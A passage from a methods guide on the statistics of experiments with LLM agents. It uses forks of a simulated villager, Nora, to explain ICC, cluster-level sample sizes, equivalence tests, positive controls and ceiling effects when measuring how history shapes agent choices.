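Skipping the subtraction inflates the share, especially when there are few answers per fork. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) used the ICC to measure how consistently agents succeed or fail at the same task. Their estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest tasks fell from 0.43 with two attempts per task to 0.30 with 64. Their formula doesn't subtract the noise in each task's average, which probably explains much of the fall. With five answers per fork, skipping the subtraction would typically give Nora's histories a share of 21% instead of 6%.

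Some statistics packages report a different ICC for yes-or-no answers. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* explains that this ICC describes an unobservable scale assumed to underlie the answers, so it should not be used directly to calculate sample size.

If a model grades free-text answers, its inconsistency adds noise to the scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 23% to 42% of the variance in two model judges' scores to measurement error. Grading each answer several times and averaging the grades reduces this error.

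### What a share of 6% means

A share of 6% means that a fork's history is a weak predictor of any single choice. Someone who always guesses that Nora will help is right 60% of the time, and guessing from each fork's true rate raises that to only about 63%. Two answers from the same fork disagree 45% of the time, compared with 48% for two answers from different forks.

The same histories matter much more over many choices. If the underlying rates follow a bell curve, about two thirds of forks help between 48% and 72% of the time. Out of 1,000 copies of a fork, about 480 would help at the lower end of that range and about 720 at the upper end. The average distance D between two randomly chosen forks is 0.14. Reporting only the 6% makes the effect of history look negligible, so a report should also give the standard deviation.

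The share is also uncertain. With 20 forks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 17%. Such estimates are often very imprecise when there are few groups, according to *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (Billot, Copas and colleagues, 2024), a guide to medical trials that assign whole groups to a treatment.

### Why more answers cannot replace more histories

So far the example shows only that histories matter, not which events in them do. To test the effect of Ben's conduct, the experimenter compares 20 forks that he betrayed with 20 that he helped, again taking 30 answers from each. If the rates within each group have the same standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the difference between the groups is:

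0.15 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.047

At the usual 5% significance level, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 13 percentage points. It would probably detect the effect of a betrayal that lowers Nora's rate of helping by that much, but would probably miss a drop of 5 points.

| Forks per group | Answers per fork | Total answers | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
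|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1,200 | 0.061 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 30 | 1,200 | 0.047 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 10 | 1,200 | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 300 | 12,000 | 0.040 | 0.11 |

Spreading the original 1,200 answers over three times as many forks helps more than collecting ten times as many answers from the same forks. Extra answers make the estimate of each fork's rate more precise, but they can't correct for chance events in the forks, such as several betrayed Noras happening to befriend the forgiving priest.

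Medical researchers face the same limit. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of breastfeeding support with 20 teams of midwives in each group. The existing breastfeeding rate was 40%, and the ICC might be as high as 0.07, close to the figures for Nora. At that ICC, the trial could not reliably detect a rise of less than 12 percentage points, however many mothers each team recruited.

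Treating all 1,200 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.028 instead of 0.047, and the experimenter would find a "significant" effect about 24% of the time even if Ben's conduct had no effect. Billot and colleagues give a real example with 22,473 patients in 38 hospitals. A correct analysis of the difference between 77.3% and 75.3% gave a p-value of 0.56, while ignoring which hospital each patient was in would have given a p-value below 0.001.

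The simplest correct method is to calculate one rate per fork and use an ordinary t-test to compare the 20 rates in one group with the 20 in the other. Billot and colleagues consider this kind of analysis particularly suitable when there are very few groups. If the forks face several dilemmas, the experimenter can average each fork's answers first, or use a statistical model with separate terms for forks and dilemmas. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes code for such a model.

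All 40 forks share the same persona and first ten days, so the comparison shows only how Ben's conduct affects this version of Nora. A general claim would require repeating the experiment with other starting characters.

### What counts as one history

Histories are independent only if each comes from a separate run of the village. Two betrayed carpenters in the same village are not independent, because a single quarrel at the inn can affect both. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated answers from a model may be independent draws from its range of possible answers, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are.

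Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, argue that a whole interacting group should count as one observation. They put eight copies of a Qwen3 model on a committee that had to divide a budget, and gave each copy one of two private briefings. Across their main conditions, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for copies in the same run ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, eight copies provide about as much information as four independent ones.

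The highest value came from copies that never interacted, so these figures don't show that conversation makes agents in a run more alike. They are also imprecise, because each condition had only five to eight runs. The better reason to count runs is that agents in the same run share events.

An experiment with very few runs can't give a convincing result. Six villages can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. An exact test compares the actual division with all the others, so, as Zheng and colleagues point out, its two-sided p-value can't be below 0.10. With four villages per group there are 70 ways, and the minimum falls to 0.03. More runs are feasible, since *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran one simulated technology forum 30 times with different random seeds.

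### Supporting a finding of no difference

Suppose the betrayed forks help 58% of the time and the helped forks 62%. The 4-point difference is smaller than its standard error, so it isn't significant. The experiment could easily have missed an effect, so this result doesn't show that betrayal has none. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a way to support a conclusion of no effect.

The experimenter first chooses an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The two groups count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin. With a margin of 10 points, the result above is inconclusive, because the interval runs from −4 to 12.

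The margin should come from the purpose of the test. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where researchers use 9 mm on a 100 mm scale because patients who improve by that much say they feel slightly better. An operator of 1,000 Noras might decide that 100 extra refusals would matter, which gives a margin of 10 points. The experimenter must set the margin before seeing the answers, or it will be tempting to choose one that the result satisfies.

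Showing equivalence takes many forks. With 20 per group and a 10-point margin, the observed difference would have to be within about 2 points, which would happen only a third of the time even if betrayal had no effect. Lakens's formula gives about 39 forks per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence with that margin, and about 155 with a 5-point margin.

Other events could also matter even if the two groups have equal averages. For example, both groups could help 60% of the time while the forks within each group differ as much as the original 20 did. Ben's conduct would then make no difference on average, but the agents' histories would still affect their choices.

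A successful equivalence test is uninformative if the betrayal never appeared in the model's input, so the experimenter should report how often the logged inputs contained the betrayal or a reflection based on it. If only 10% did, the test mostly compared versions of Nora who did not remember what Ben had done.

The test also needs a positive control, a condition that should change the answers if the probe works. One version of Nora could have no history and a persona that describes her as ruthless and indifferent to strangers. If she pays for the medicine as often as the other versions do, the probe can't detect even a large difference in character. A milder persona, such as "somewhat wary of strangers", would help show whether the probe can detect a smaller difference.

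The positive control has to use the same probe as the main test. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas. On a personality questionnaire, personas assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of 1.1 to 13.7 standard deviations, depending on the model, while groups of people usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5. But on the 131 moral dilemmas that Liu and colleagues used, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. A persona could therefore pass a control that used a personality questionnaire even if the moral probe couldn't detect anything.

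### Choices that nearly every copy makes

In Xiao and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for every persona on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. A question that always gets the same answer can't reveal differences between histories. The same problem arises if the medicine costs one credit and all 30 copies of a fork pay.

Thirty out of thirty does not mean that the fork always helps. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the upper limit for the rate of an event that never occurred in n trials:

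upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so 30 trials without a refusal give an upper limit on the refusal rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%. A common shortcut, the "rule of 3" described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives 10%. A fork that refuses 5% of the time would still accept in all 30 trials about one time in five, so two forks that never refused in testing may have different refusal rates. To show that the refusal rate is below 1%, the experimenter would need 299 trials without a refusal.

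A ceiling can also make a real effect hard to detect. Suppose Ben's help multiplies the odds that Nora pays by 1.6. If she would otherwise pay half the time, her rate rises from 50% to 62%. If she would otherwise pay 98% of the time, it rises only to 98.7%, a difference that no experiment of this size would detect. The experimenter should first run the cost ladder on a small scale to find a price at which Nora pays roughly half the time.

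### Comparing history with persona and model

The size of a history effect is easier to judge when compared with the effects of persona and model on the same probe. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) offers a partial template because it separately measures sampling noise, the effect of prompt wording and the spread between models. The experimenter could add two conditions, one with 20 histories for a single persona and one with 20 personas that have no history. Suppose that, after subtracting noise, the rate of paying for the medicine has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across histories, 25 across personas and 30 across models. The rate would then vary about half as much across histories as across personas.

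To compare the effects of histories across models, the experimenter should give each model the same stored memories. If each model went through a separate simulated fortnight, the histories would differ as well as the models. Results from four or five models apply only to those models, because so few can't show how much models vary in general.

Published figures give only a rough idea of what to expect. In Costa and colleagues' test of moral questionnaires, persona accounted for roughly 87% of the variation in individual ratings by Grok 4, one of the noisiest models. That figure isn't comparable with the 6% for Nora's histories, because the test used a low temperature, which reduced noise and so raised persona's share of the variation. In Xiao and colleagues' test of self-introductions, which used the models' default settings, persona accounted for 17% to 51% of the variation in writing style.

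Zheng and colleagues did vary history among same-model agents. Their copies talked in pairs for 30 rounds and then retook a short personality test unrelated to budgets. Their scores on the five traits changed by a total of about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had the same briefings but had not talked, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

The measure counts changes in either direction, so noise raises it too. Copies with neither briefings nor conversations changed by about 1.0 to 1.2 points in total, compared with 1.6 to 1.7 for those that talked. However, the effect remained when the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes most of that noise. Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing alone showed about three quarters of the effect, and the remaining quarter was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the change therefore came from accumulating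 text rather than dealing with others. The researchers measured personality immediately afterwards, so the results provide little evidence about lasting values. The effect also varied by model and was close to zero for DeepSeek-V3.

An update to the model during the experiment could change the answers more than the betrayal did. When Costa and Vicente retrained four models on harmless, secure code, the consistency of each persona's repeated moral ratings fell by 60% on average.

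### Reading the pattern of results

An experiment that tests style, relationships, stated values and costly choices on many probes will produce some differences by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *A validity-guided workflow* therefore recommends naming one or a few main comparisons in advance, correcting for how many there are, and labelling the rest exploratory. For Nora, the main comparison could be between how often the betrayed forks and the helped forks pay for a stranger's medicine at one fixed price.

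Each "only" in the table below means that the forks do not differ on the other measures, so each of those measures needs an equivalence test. Without those tests, "stated values only" may just mean that the experiment measured statements more precisely than actions.

| Forks differ in | Conclusion if the controls hold | Likeliest false cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | History changed how the agent talks, but not how it treats people or what it values | The other probes were so easy that every fork gave the same answer | Use harder cases and a strong persona |
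| Relationships only | The agent is grateful to some people or resents them, but treats strangers the same | Probes about strangers did not retrieve the event | Put the event directly into the input |
| Stated values only | History changed what the agent says it values, but not what it does | The agent repeated a sentence about its values from its memory | Remove the sentence and ask again |
| Stated values and costly choices | History changed how the agent weighs considerations, including when this costs it something | The forks had different beliefs about the case or different amounts to lose | Ask what each fork believes and give all forks equal savings |
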